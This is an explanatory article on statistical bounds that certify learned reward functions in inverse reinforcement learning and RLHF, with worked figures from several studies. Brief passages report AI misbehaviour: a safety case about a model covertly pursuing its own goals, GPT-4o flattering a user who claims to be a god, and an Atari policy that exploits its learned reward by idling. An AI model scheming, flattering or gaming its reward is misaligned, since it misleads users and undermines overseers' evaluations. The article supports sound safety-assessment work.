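# Which statistical guarantees can certify a learned objective

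## What a statistical guarantee about a learned objective says

A learned objective is a reward or cost function that an algorithm infers from human data, rather than one a programmer writes. Developers use one when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it, as with lifting a patient out of bed or answering a question helpfully. They then train an AI system to score well on the inferred function. Human data are always finite and often noisy, so the inferred function may be wrong, and a system that scores well on it may still behave badly. Several kinds of statistical inequality bound such errors with a stated probability, often 95%. They differ in which error they bound and in what the probability refers to.

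### From human data to a trained policy

One way to learn an objective is inverse reinforcement learning. An expert performs a task, and the algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains what the expert did. If the expert drives several routes through a city, the algorithm might look for the weights on travel time, tolls and comfort that would make those routes good choices. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Demonstrations therefore narrow the choice of reward function but don't determine it. At the extreme, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal.

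The other common source is comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip, and a second network learned to choose actions that maximised the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious formula.

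Language-model developers use the same idea on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. A reward model is a learned objective in the form of a network that scores outputs. The usual version assumes that a person choosing between answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ prefers $y_1$ with probability

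$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Only differences in score matter in it, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

The system that comes out of the last step follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions or outputs. The natural measure of a bad policy is its policy loss, also called regret: how much worse it does than the best possible policy, with the true objective scoring both. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

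$$V^{*}_{R^*} - V^{\pi}_{R^*},$$

where $R^*$ is the demonstrator's true reward function, $V^{\pi}_{R^*}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average (with later rewards discounted), and $V^{*}_{R^*}$ is the most that any policy could earn. Since nobody knows $R^*$, nobody can compute the loss directly, and a bound has to stand in for it. The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged and doubles the loss, so Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the reward's weights to sum to one. A policy loss of 0.1 means nothing until somebody has made a choice of this kind.

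### Where a number enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and high-rise housing builders have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their policies for advanced models. The argument rests on a risk assessment, in which engineers identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, set an acceptable level of risk and record how they bring the system below it.

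A statistical bound can support comparing a risk with its limit. In Brown and Niekum's example, a hospital robot has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient. Before deployment, its policy loss should fall within an allowable margin with high confidence. If the bound is too high, the robot requests more demonstrations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar check on single actions while a system is running. A verifier would reject any action for which an upper bound on the probability of harm exceeded an acceptable level.

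The comparison works only if the safety case specifies what the number measures. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The argument did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also looked for a description of the system, its environment and the period for which the argument would stay valid. A bound on policy loss needs all of these, plus an argument connecting lost reward to actual injury or damage. Feakins and colleagues add that testing is only one part of a safety case. In their example, aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development,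 and a record of crash-free test flights would not be enough.

### Three inequalities and their probabilities

The simplest guarantee is a concentration bound, a limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true average. Suppose a developer has finished training a reward model $f$ and now checks it on $n$ new comparisons. Write $\hat L(f)$ for the share it gets wrong and $L(f)$ for the share it would get wrong over the whole population of comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives, gives with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$

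$$L(f) \le \hat L(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 1,000 comparisons, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The result holds regardless of how hard the comparisons are or how $f$ works, provided that the comparisons are i.i.d. (independent draws from one unchanging distribution) and $f$ is fixed before they are drawn.

That last condition rules out applying the formula to the data that trained $f$. A model chosen because it did well on a sample tends to do better on that sample than on new data. If the developer used the same sample to choose among $M$ candidates, a valid bound replaces $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with $\ln(M/\varepsilon)$. With 100 candidates, this widens the margin above to 6.2 points. For a neural network with continuous weights, $M$ is infinite, so this correction gives no finite bound.

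PAC-Bayes bounds repair this. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a distribution $\pi$ over all the models that training could produce, called the prior. Training then yields another distribution $\rho$, for example the trained weights with some random noise added. A version due to David McAllester, which Alquier reproduces, gives with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, for every $\rho$ at once,

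$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[L(f)] \le \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[\hat L(f)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\varepsilon) + \tfrac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}}.$$

The new term, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\rho$ has moved from $\pi$. It is zero if training changed nothing and grows as $\rho$ concentrates on models to which $\pi$ gave little weight. If there are only $M$ models, $\pi$ weights them equally and $\rho$ puts all its weight on one, the divergence equals $\ln M$, the same amount as before. The prior $\pi$ is a reference point and need not express anyone's belief. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. In this basic form, the bound covers the average error of models drawn at random from $\rho$, so it does not directly bound the error of one particular network.

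A credible bound starts from Bayes' rule instead. The analyst chooses a prior over reward functions, which now does express belief, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed behaviour under each reward function. Together with the demonstrations $D$ they yield a posterior distribution, $P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$. A given policy has some policy loss under each possible $R$, so the posterior over reward functions is also a posterior over losses. The bound is a quantile of it:

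$$\nu_\alpha = \inf\{z : P(\text{policy loss} \le z \mid D) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Brown and Niekum bound a policy's loss by drawing many reward functions from the posterior, calculating the loss under each one, sorting the losses and taking a high value. The level $\alpha$ is the share of posterior probability that the bound covers. A separate confidence level, $1-\delta$, which they set at 95%, accounts for the sampling error from drawing only finitely many reward functions. Drawing more reward functions reduces this error but adds no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

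| Bound | What is random | What is fixed | What "95%" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | The sample of test cases | The model and the distribution of cases | At least 95% of the samples that might have come up give a true bound |
| PAC-Bayes | The sample, which can be the training data | The distribution of cases and the prior $\pi$ | At least 95% of possible samples give a bound that is true for every $\rho$ |
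| Posterior quantile | The reward function | The demonstrations, the prior and the likelihood | The posterior gives at least 95% probability to reward functions under which the policy loss is within the bound |

The 95% in a Hoeffding or PAC-Bayes bound thus describes the procedure, which produces a true bound for at least 95% of the samples it could be given. Once the sample is drawn, the resulting bound is either true or false, and the inequality does not give a 95% probability that it is true. A posterior quantile does give a probability for the particular bound, but only to someone who accepts the prior and the likelihood. It does not guarantee that 95% of such bounds would be true for a demonstrator whose real reward function had low probability under the prior.

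Any of these bounds can be valid but vacuous, meaning no tighter than what people knew without data, such as an error rate of at most 100%. Alquier gives the example of a small image classifier with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. The bound on its error rate is several times larger than 100%. Bounds for deep networks were normally vacuous until *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) presented informative PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with millions of parameters. Vacuity is harder to spot in a credible bound, because the prior already implies a quantile before there are any demonstrations. A credible bound may therefore look tight only because of the prior, which can be checked by comparing it with the quantile under the prior alone.

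### What lies between the bound and the claim

A safety case based on a learned objective has to use recorded human judgements to support a claim about how a system will behave. There are three gaps between the judgements and the claim. The sampling gap is between the cases people checked and the population those cases came from. The measurement gap is between the quantity in the data and what people want. The distribution gap is between the population that supplied the data and the one the trained policy encounters or creates.

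The Hoeffding and PAC-Bayes bounds stated above address only the sampling gap. Lambert distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. An overfitted model has memorised its examples, and its accuracy falls on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model improves on the metric, on new examples as well as old, but the metric is wrong. A bound on the error over new comparisons protects against overfitting. It cannot detect that raters reward something their employer would not want, because a reward model that predicted those raters perfectly would have an error rate of zero. Lambert cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model affirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet, and notes that preference data can reinforce such flattery if it overweights supportive answers.

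The distribution gap opens because training changes what the system produces. People compare answers from an early version of the model, and optimisation then pushes later versions towards whatever scores well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the policy moving further and further from the one that generated the comparisons, while the reward model continues to score it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) raises the possibility that the reward model learns that longer answers tend to win. That rule may hold well enough among the original answers but fail among the very long ones that optimisation later produces. For this reason, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true reward that the resulting policy achieves, not by the learned reward's accuracy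 on the original data.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the gaps into one inequality for language models. They take the score that a policy earns from its reward model on a finite set of prompts, less a penalty for straying from the starting model, and ask how far this can be from the score it would earn over all prompts under the true reward. The difference is at most

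$$\text{sampling error} + C\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}} + \text{clipping error}.$$

The clipping error comes from a numerical shortcut in computing the penalty and can be ignored here. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of prompts $n$ grows. Drawing more answers to each prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts. Testing on more prompts does not change the middle term.

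In that term, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the average squared difference between the learned reward and the true one, over the kind of data that trained the reward model. It includes the measurement gap and any error from having too few labels. Tang and colleagues note that it is "typically not directly observable" from preference labels, and their theorem assumes that it is bounded but does not estimate it. The factor $C$ covers the distribution gap by measuring how much more often the policy produces certain prompt-and-answer pairs than the training data did. If a policy gives only answers of a kind that made up 1% of the training data, and in the same relative proportions, $C$ is 10, and a typical reward error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes a possible error of 0.5. If the policy produces answers that the training distribution could never have contained, $C$ has no finite value and the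 theorem gives no bound.

Brown and Niekum's posterior quantile bounds policy loss under the true reward, which is close to what a safety case needs, but it closes the other two gaps by assumption. Their method takes as given how the environment responds to every action, so it can calculate which states the policy will reach and what reward it will earn there. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the demonstrator picks better actions with exponentially higher probability, at a rate the analyst has to choose. The same demonstrations would give a different 95% bound under a different assumed rate. Bengio and colleagues' bounds on harm likewise require that the prior gave some weight to the true theory of the world.

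## Worst-case and Bayesian bounds from the same demonstrations

Brown and Niekum measured how much a Bayesian bound's assumptions tighten it. In simulated worlds where they knew the true reward function, they computed two upper bounds on the policy loss of the same learned policy. The worst-case bound came from a concentration inequality and holds for every reward function in a broad class. The Bayesian bound came from a posterior that concentrates on reward functions that would explain the demonstrator's behavior. After a single demonstration, the worst-case bound was about 150 times the Bayesian bound.

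### The worst-case route

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the example of driving. Drivers trade off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else, but few could write down the weights they use. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward of a state $s$ is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. Each feature lies between 0 and 1. For example, one might equal 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

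The linear form makes it possible to work with counts instead of rewards. Let

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

be the expected feature counts of a policy $\pi$, meaning how much of each feature it encounters, with every later step discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$. The value of the policy is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so the expert's policy $\pi_E$ beats a learned policy $\pi$ by

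$$w^* \cdot (\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)).$$

If the two policies have nearly the same feature counts, this gap is small for every permitted $w^*$, so the learner can perform about as well as the expert without finding out what the expert wanted. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy, or a random mixture of policies, whose counts are close to the expert's. The gap equals policy loss only if the expert is optimal, because a learner that matches a mediocre expert still falls short of the best policy.

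The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows the expert's expected counts exactly. An analyst has to estimate them by averaging over $m$ demonstrated trajectories. A discounted count lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ puts it between 0 and 1, where Hoeffding's inequality applies. For any one feature $i$, with estimate $\hat\mu_i$,

$$P\big((1-\gamma)\,|\mu_i - \hat\mu_i| > \tau\big) \le 2e^{-2\tau^2 m}.$$

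The bound has to cover all $k$ features at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than $\tau$ is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is $2k e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. Abbeel and Ng set $\tau = (1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. This keeps the distance between the true and estimated count vectors within $\varepsilon/2$ and leaves the other $\varepsilon/2$ for the algorithm's own failure to match the estimate. Requiring the failure probability to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

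$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With that many demonstrations, the learned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the true weights are.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the same problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look as bad as possible relative to the expert. Since the weights sum to 1, the opponent does best by putting everything on the single feature where the learner compares worst. Only the largest of the $k$ estimation errors then matters, and the factor $k$ in front of the logarithm disappears. Leaving aside errors in planning and in the choice of features, a sufficient number of demonstrations is

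$$m \ge \frac{18}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The 18 contains a factor of nine, because the proof lets sampling error use up only a third of $\varepsilon$. The new formula is therefore an improvement only with more than nine features. Syed and Schapire believed that their analysis of sample size also applied to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and Brown and Niekum used it that way. Solved for $\varepsilon$, it becomes an upper limit on the loss from a fixed number of demonstrations:

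$$\varepsilon = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}}.$$

This limit depends on the number of demonstrations but not on what the demonstrator did in them, so it is the same for an expert who crosses a swamp as for one who walks around it.

### The Bayesian route

The Bayesian calculation uses the actions themselves. To do so it needs a likelihood, and Brown and Niekum took the usual one, in which a demonstrator in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

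$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

Here $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The constant $c$ is the rationality parameter, which later papers call $\beta$. At $c = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random, and when $c$ is large it almost always picks the best action. The prior is uniform over all weight vectors whose absolute values sum to 1. The computation has three steps.

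1. Draw reward functions from the posterior. The algorithm (Markov chain Monte Carlo) proposes a small change to the weights, works out the optimal behaviour under the new reward, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well it explains the demonstrated actions. In the grid worlds described below, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 such steps, threw away the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which leaves 495 reward functions.
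2. Compute the policy loss under each one and sort the losses. With 495 of them, the 0.95 quantile is at about the 471st place.
3. Move further up the list to allow for sampling error. A normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives the position $\lceil N\alpha + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \rceil$ for 95% confidence. For $N = 495$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, that is the 478th place.

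The reported bound is therefore the 478th smallest of 495 simulated losses. The allowance in the last step treats the draws as independent, but successive draws from a Markov chain are dependent. Keeping only every twentieth draw reduces this dependence.

Brown and Niekum also deleted repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because they found that very frequent pairs could distort the result. Thirty left turns at the same spot therefore count as one. This may be sensible, but the resulting distribution is not quite the posterior that the stated likelihood implies.

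Unlike the counting argument, this procedure can evaluate any policy, including a hand-written one. It also accepts fragments of demonstrations, and it compares the policy with the best possible policy under each reward function rather than with the expert.

### Two hundred grid worlds

For the main comparison, Brown and Niekum generated 200 worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and they drew each type's reward at random. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. The discount factor was 0.9. Demonstrations were 100 steps long and followed the optimal policy, so Brown and Niekum set $c$ to 100. Both bounds applied to the policy that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned.

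The table shows the results along with three rows of arithmetic that help to interpret them.

| Upper limit on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, published figures | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |
| Worst-case bound, recalculated from the formula above | 101.9 | 45.6 | 34.0 |
| Hoeffding's inequality applied directly | 17.0 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
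| Largest loss possible | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bayesian bound, 0.99 quantile | 1.1428 | 0.2937 | 0.1535 |
| Bayesian bound, 0.95 quantile | 0.9372 | 0.2532 | 0.1328 |

The published worst-case figures are all vacuous. Every cell has exactly one active feature, and the absolute weights sum to 1, so the best and worst terrain can differ in reward by at most 1. A policy can therefore lose at most 1 per step, so its total discounted loss over an infinite horizon is at most $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

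The worst-case bound shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. The published bound is 142.59 for one demonstration. At that rate, it becomes informative, dropping below 10, at 204 demonstrations, and it takes 23,146 to reach 0.9372, the Bayesian bound for a single demonstration. The published figures are somewhat too high for the settings that Brown and Niekum describe. With eight features, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives 101.9 for one demonstration. The bound then becomes informative at 104 demonstrations and reaches 0.9372 at about 11,800. With either starting value, it is vacuous at one, five and nine demonstrations.

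Much of the remaining looseness comes from the proof rather than from the lack of a prior. The bound in the third row of the table starts from the inequality for a single feature, takes a union bound over eight features, and uses the fact that only the largest error matters. It is about $17/\sqrt{m}$ plus any remaining mismatch between the learned policy's counts and the demonstrated ones, which the analyst can measure. If the match is close, the bound is informative from the third demonstration and reaches 0.9372 at about 330 demonstrations. A good part of the gap in sample size was therefore avoidable, but a large part remains, since at nine demonstrations even this bound is more than 40 times the Bayesian one.

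That remaining difference has several sources. The counting argument counts a 100-step trajectory as one observation, while the likelihood uses every distinct choice in it as evidence. The likelihood also rules out reward functions under which the demonstrator's choices would have been foolish, while the counting argument still allows them. Finally, the demonstrations cycled through the nine possible starting cells, so nine demonstrations covered every start. Between one demonstration and nine, the Bayesian bound fell by a factor of seven and the worst-case bound by a factor of three.

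A tight bound is useful only if it is usually true. Brown and Niekum measured accuracy as the share of trials in which the bound was at least as large as the true loss. It was 0.98 for the 0.95 quantile, and 1.0 for both the 0.99 quantile and the worst-case bound. These are good results, but the simulation favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true weights at random from the same family over which their prior was uniform, and the demonstrators' competence matched the likelihood model. Under those conditions, a 0.95 quantile should in theory hold at least about 95% of the time. The experiment confirms that the sampling works and that a few hundred draws are enough, but it does not test how well the bounds hold for someone whose values are unlikely under the prior.

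The accuracy also varied with the policy under evaluation. In a separate test, Brown and Niekum changed the optimal policy's action to a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, accuracy at every quantile except the 0.99 fell as the policy got worse. With nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for a policy that was wrong in more than three quarters of the cells. This test is more relevant to a safety case than one on nearly correct policies, because the bound matters most when the policy is bad.

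### Ranking drivers from one demonstration

The second experiment used a simulated highway with three lanes and an off-road strip on each side. The agent drove faster than the traffic and had to change lanes to avoid it. Brown and Niekum recorded one demonstration of 100 steps in which the driver switched lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They then asked which of three ready-made policies was closest to what this driver wanted.

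The worst-case bound in this experiment was simpler than Syed and Schapire's. It used the largest difference between the demonstration's feature counts and the policy's, with no allowance for sampling error. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Bayesian bound (0.95 quantile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
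| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy worst of the three, below even the policy that aims at other cars. A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so lane choice affects the feature counts more than collisions do. The demonstrator used all three lanes while the safe policy kept to the right, so their lane counts differ greatly. The policy that ignores traffic changes lanes at random, as the demonstrator did, so its lane counts are closer.

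The worst-case bound is still valid here, because the safe policy would have been a poor one if the demonstrator had hated the right lane more than anything else. But its ranking is useless for choosing a policy, because an upper limit on loss can be high merely for lack of evidence. The Bayesian method ranked the policies correctly because it used the driver's individual choices, and a driver who repeatedly leaves a lane just before reaching another car probably cares about avoiding collisions.

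Even so, a bound on policy loss is a poor guide to how much damage a policy does. The policy with 13.65 collisions has a Bayesian bound only 0.24 higher than the policy with none. An assessor who set the acceptable loss at 1.1 would have approved both.

Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid world with red and white terrain, a single demonstration avoided the red cells, which showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. The most likely reward function made red only slightly worse, so the policy for it would cross red cells. Changing one action at a time to reduce the 0.99 quantile produced a policy that avoided them. An analyst who does this should compute the final bound from fresh samples, because the policy will have been tuned to the old ones.

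### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

The demonstrators in the main experiment never made a mistake. Brown and Niekum therefore repeated the grid-world test with demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time, and tried several values of the rationality parameter.

With $c$ above 1 and up to 10, the Bayesian bound was still highly accurate and tighter than the feature-count bound. With $c = 50$, it often fell below the true loss. Brown and Niekum note that earlier studies with expert demonstrators had used values between 25 and 500, a range that includes 50.

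The size of the exponent explains the failure. Suppose an action is worse than the best one by 0.1 in total discounted reward. With $c = 5$, the model's odds that the demonstrator picks the better action are about 1.6 to 1, so an occasional slip is unsurprising. With $c = 50$, the odds are 148 to 1, and a slip moves the posterior towards reward functions under which it was a good choice. A few such slips can concentrate the posterior on the wrong reward function, and the quantile of the policy loss is then computed under rewards that the demonstrator does not have.

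Raising $c$ tightened the bound at every step, including steps where the bound no longer held. A developer who tried several values of $c$ and reported the tightest bound would therefore be reporting the least reliable one. Brown and Niekum left the choice of $c$ for a particular demonstrator and task to future work.

The worst-case approach has no such parameter. It avoids the problem by giving a weaker guarantee, which only limits how far the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator performs poorly, the learned policy may also perform poorly without violating the guarantee.

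### Beyond small simulated worlds

The main practical obstacle to the Bayesian method was computing time, because every candidate reward function requires solving the whole task again, which takes hours of training for a video game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this repeated training by using rankings of whole demonstrations as evidence instead of individual actions, with the Bradley–Terry model as the likelihood. The method trains a network to summarise each screen in 64 numbers, freezes it, and places the posterior only on the 64 weights that turn those numbers into a reward. A laptop can then draw 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes.

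They tested the method on Atari games, using 12 mediocre demonstrations ranked by their true scores, and computed a lower limit on the reward a policy would earn. In Beam Rider, one policy exploited the learned reward by doing nothing until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. It scored zero in the game, but its average predicted reward was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best trained player. Its lower limit, the 5th percentile of predicted reward, was −1,557.1, against 31.5 for that player. An assessor using the lower limit would therefore have rejected the useless policy despite its higher average.

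In Breakout the bound ranked two policies in the wrong order. A policy that scored 401 had a lower limit of −370.2, while one that never released the ball, and so scored nothing, had a limit of 1.0. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the demonstrations gave no evidence on whether clearing the upper rows of bricks was desirable. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked run from each of the two policies, the limits changed to 289.1 and −13.5. As on the highway, a bad bound may reflect missing evidence rather than bad behaviour. These experiments test only the ranking of policies. The learned reward has an arbitrary scale, so nobody can compare its limits with game scores to see how often they hold.

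Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound into a rule for when a robot may stop asking for demonstrations. They divided policy loss by the optimal policy's advantage over a random one, so a threshold of 0.1 allows the loss of a tenth of that advantage. For that threshold, on grids with four features, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires 1,624,056 demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires 3,654,126. Under the Bayesian rule, demonstrations ended after the demonstrator had shown what to do in only part of a small grid.

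Trinh and colleagues also tested the rule on 11 people, who gave demonstrations in a grid world and a driving simulator. Participants chose suboptimally 14% of the time in the grid world and 8% in the simulator, even though they were following reward functions they had been given or had designed. The rule ended the demonstrations after they had covered 22% and 25% of the states, respectively, and participants rated the resulting policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5. These ratings were higher than those for two simpler stopping rules, but the differences were not statistically significant. In simulations with noisy demonstrators, the robot stopped too early less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues still recommend a calibration stage to estimate each person's rationality parameter, which they had not carried out.

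The learner can instead choose which situations the expert demonstrates. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) proved the first guarantee of this kind for experts who make mistakes. Their method keeps requesting demonstrations until the posterior probability that the loss is below $\varepsilon$ is at least $1-\delta$. The theorem bounds the expected number of requests, but the bound is extremely loose. For a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a rationality parameter of 4 and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it is about 1.5 trillion. In their experiment on a grid of that size, the best version of the method met the same standard within 50 requests. The useful certificate is therefore the posterior when the method stops, which depends on the prior and on a rationality parameter that they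 assume is known.

Researchers have also continued to work without priors. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the learner knows how the environment works, and derived Hoeffding-style intervals for the reward itself. The number of samples grows in proportion to $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$, for a task of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions. With 81 states, four actions, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about 32 million samples before constants and logarithms. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, extended such results to continuous states and actions, which robots need, but assumed an optimal expert and smoothly varying dynamics.

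Results from 2026 make fuller use of the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the squared error in the reward's parameters falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, and its upper bounds allow for an expert who does not fit the model. The error itself falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it still takes about four times as many demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs ellipsoidal confidence sets for the reward from actively chosen demonstrations, but assumes that the expert fits the model. Some assumption about the expert seems necessary to train a new policy on the learned reward. As *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out, demonstrations alone give no information about how any policy other than the expert's performs under the true reward.

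For language models, the closest counterpart is an auditing method. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) paired outputs from a model trained to avoid toxic language with outputs from the original model, and treated the trained model's output as the preferred one in each pair. They then inferred a posterior over reward functions, again with a linear reward on fixed features, a Gaussian prior and a fixed rationality parameter. They divided the data into rounds and took a shrinking posterior as evidence that the model's objective was becoming clearer. They also fine-tuned the original model on the inferred reward, and toxicity fell about as much as it had under the real reward.

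This applies the Bayesian method in settings far from grid worlds, but it produces diagnostics, not a bound on policy loss. A shrinking posterior is also weaker evidence than it looks. With the wrong rationality parameter, it can shrink around the wrong reward, as it did in Brown and Niekum's noisy grid worlds. And when two reward functions predict the same behaviour, only the prior can distinguish them, however much data there is.

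## What Bayesian bounds assume about the truth

A credible bound can depend on the prior no matter how much data there is, so an assessor needs to know when the bound also holds for the real demonstrator.

In Brown and Niekum's main experiment, the 95% bounds held as often as they should, but the true reward functions were drawn from the prior. An assessor deals with one demonstrator, whose reward function was not drawn from any prior, so the method's bounds for that person might hold every time or never.

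For some models, given enough data, a 95% credible set contains the true parameter in about 95% of possible samples, whatever that parameter is. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, described in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), which applies to smooth models with a fixed number of parameters if the prior rules out no region. As the data grow, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate. The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no assurance about nine demonstrations. It also requires a correctly specified model, which Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, defines as one where some parameter value reproduces the process that generated the data. Jewson thinks analysts almost never have such a model in practice.

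### Bounding the harm from one action

Bengio and colleagues looked for a bound that holds for the true theory itself, not only on average over the prior. In their paper on the Bayesian oracle, the analyst starts with a prior over a countable list of theories. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm, a yes-or-no event, from any proposed action.

They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who is right about a danger. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate would be safe, but then a single implausible theory could block everything. The compromise is to weigh each theory's pessimism by its posterior probability. For a proposed action in context $x$ and data $D$, the checker looks for the theory

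$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound.

The first result assumes that the observations are i.i.d., that the true theory $\tau^*$ is on the list with a prior weight above zero, and that no two theories give the observations the same distribution. The posterior weight of $\tau^*$ then tends to 1, so after some number $N$ of observations it stays above the weight of every other theory. From then on the bound holds, because the cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ has no more weight than $\tau^*$ but at least as large a product of weight and probability of harm, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

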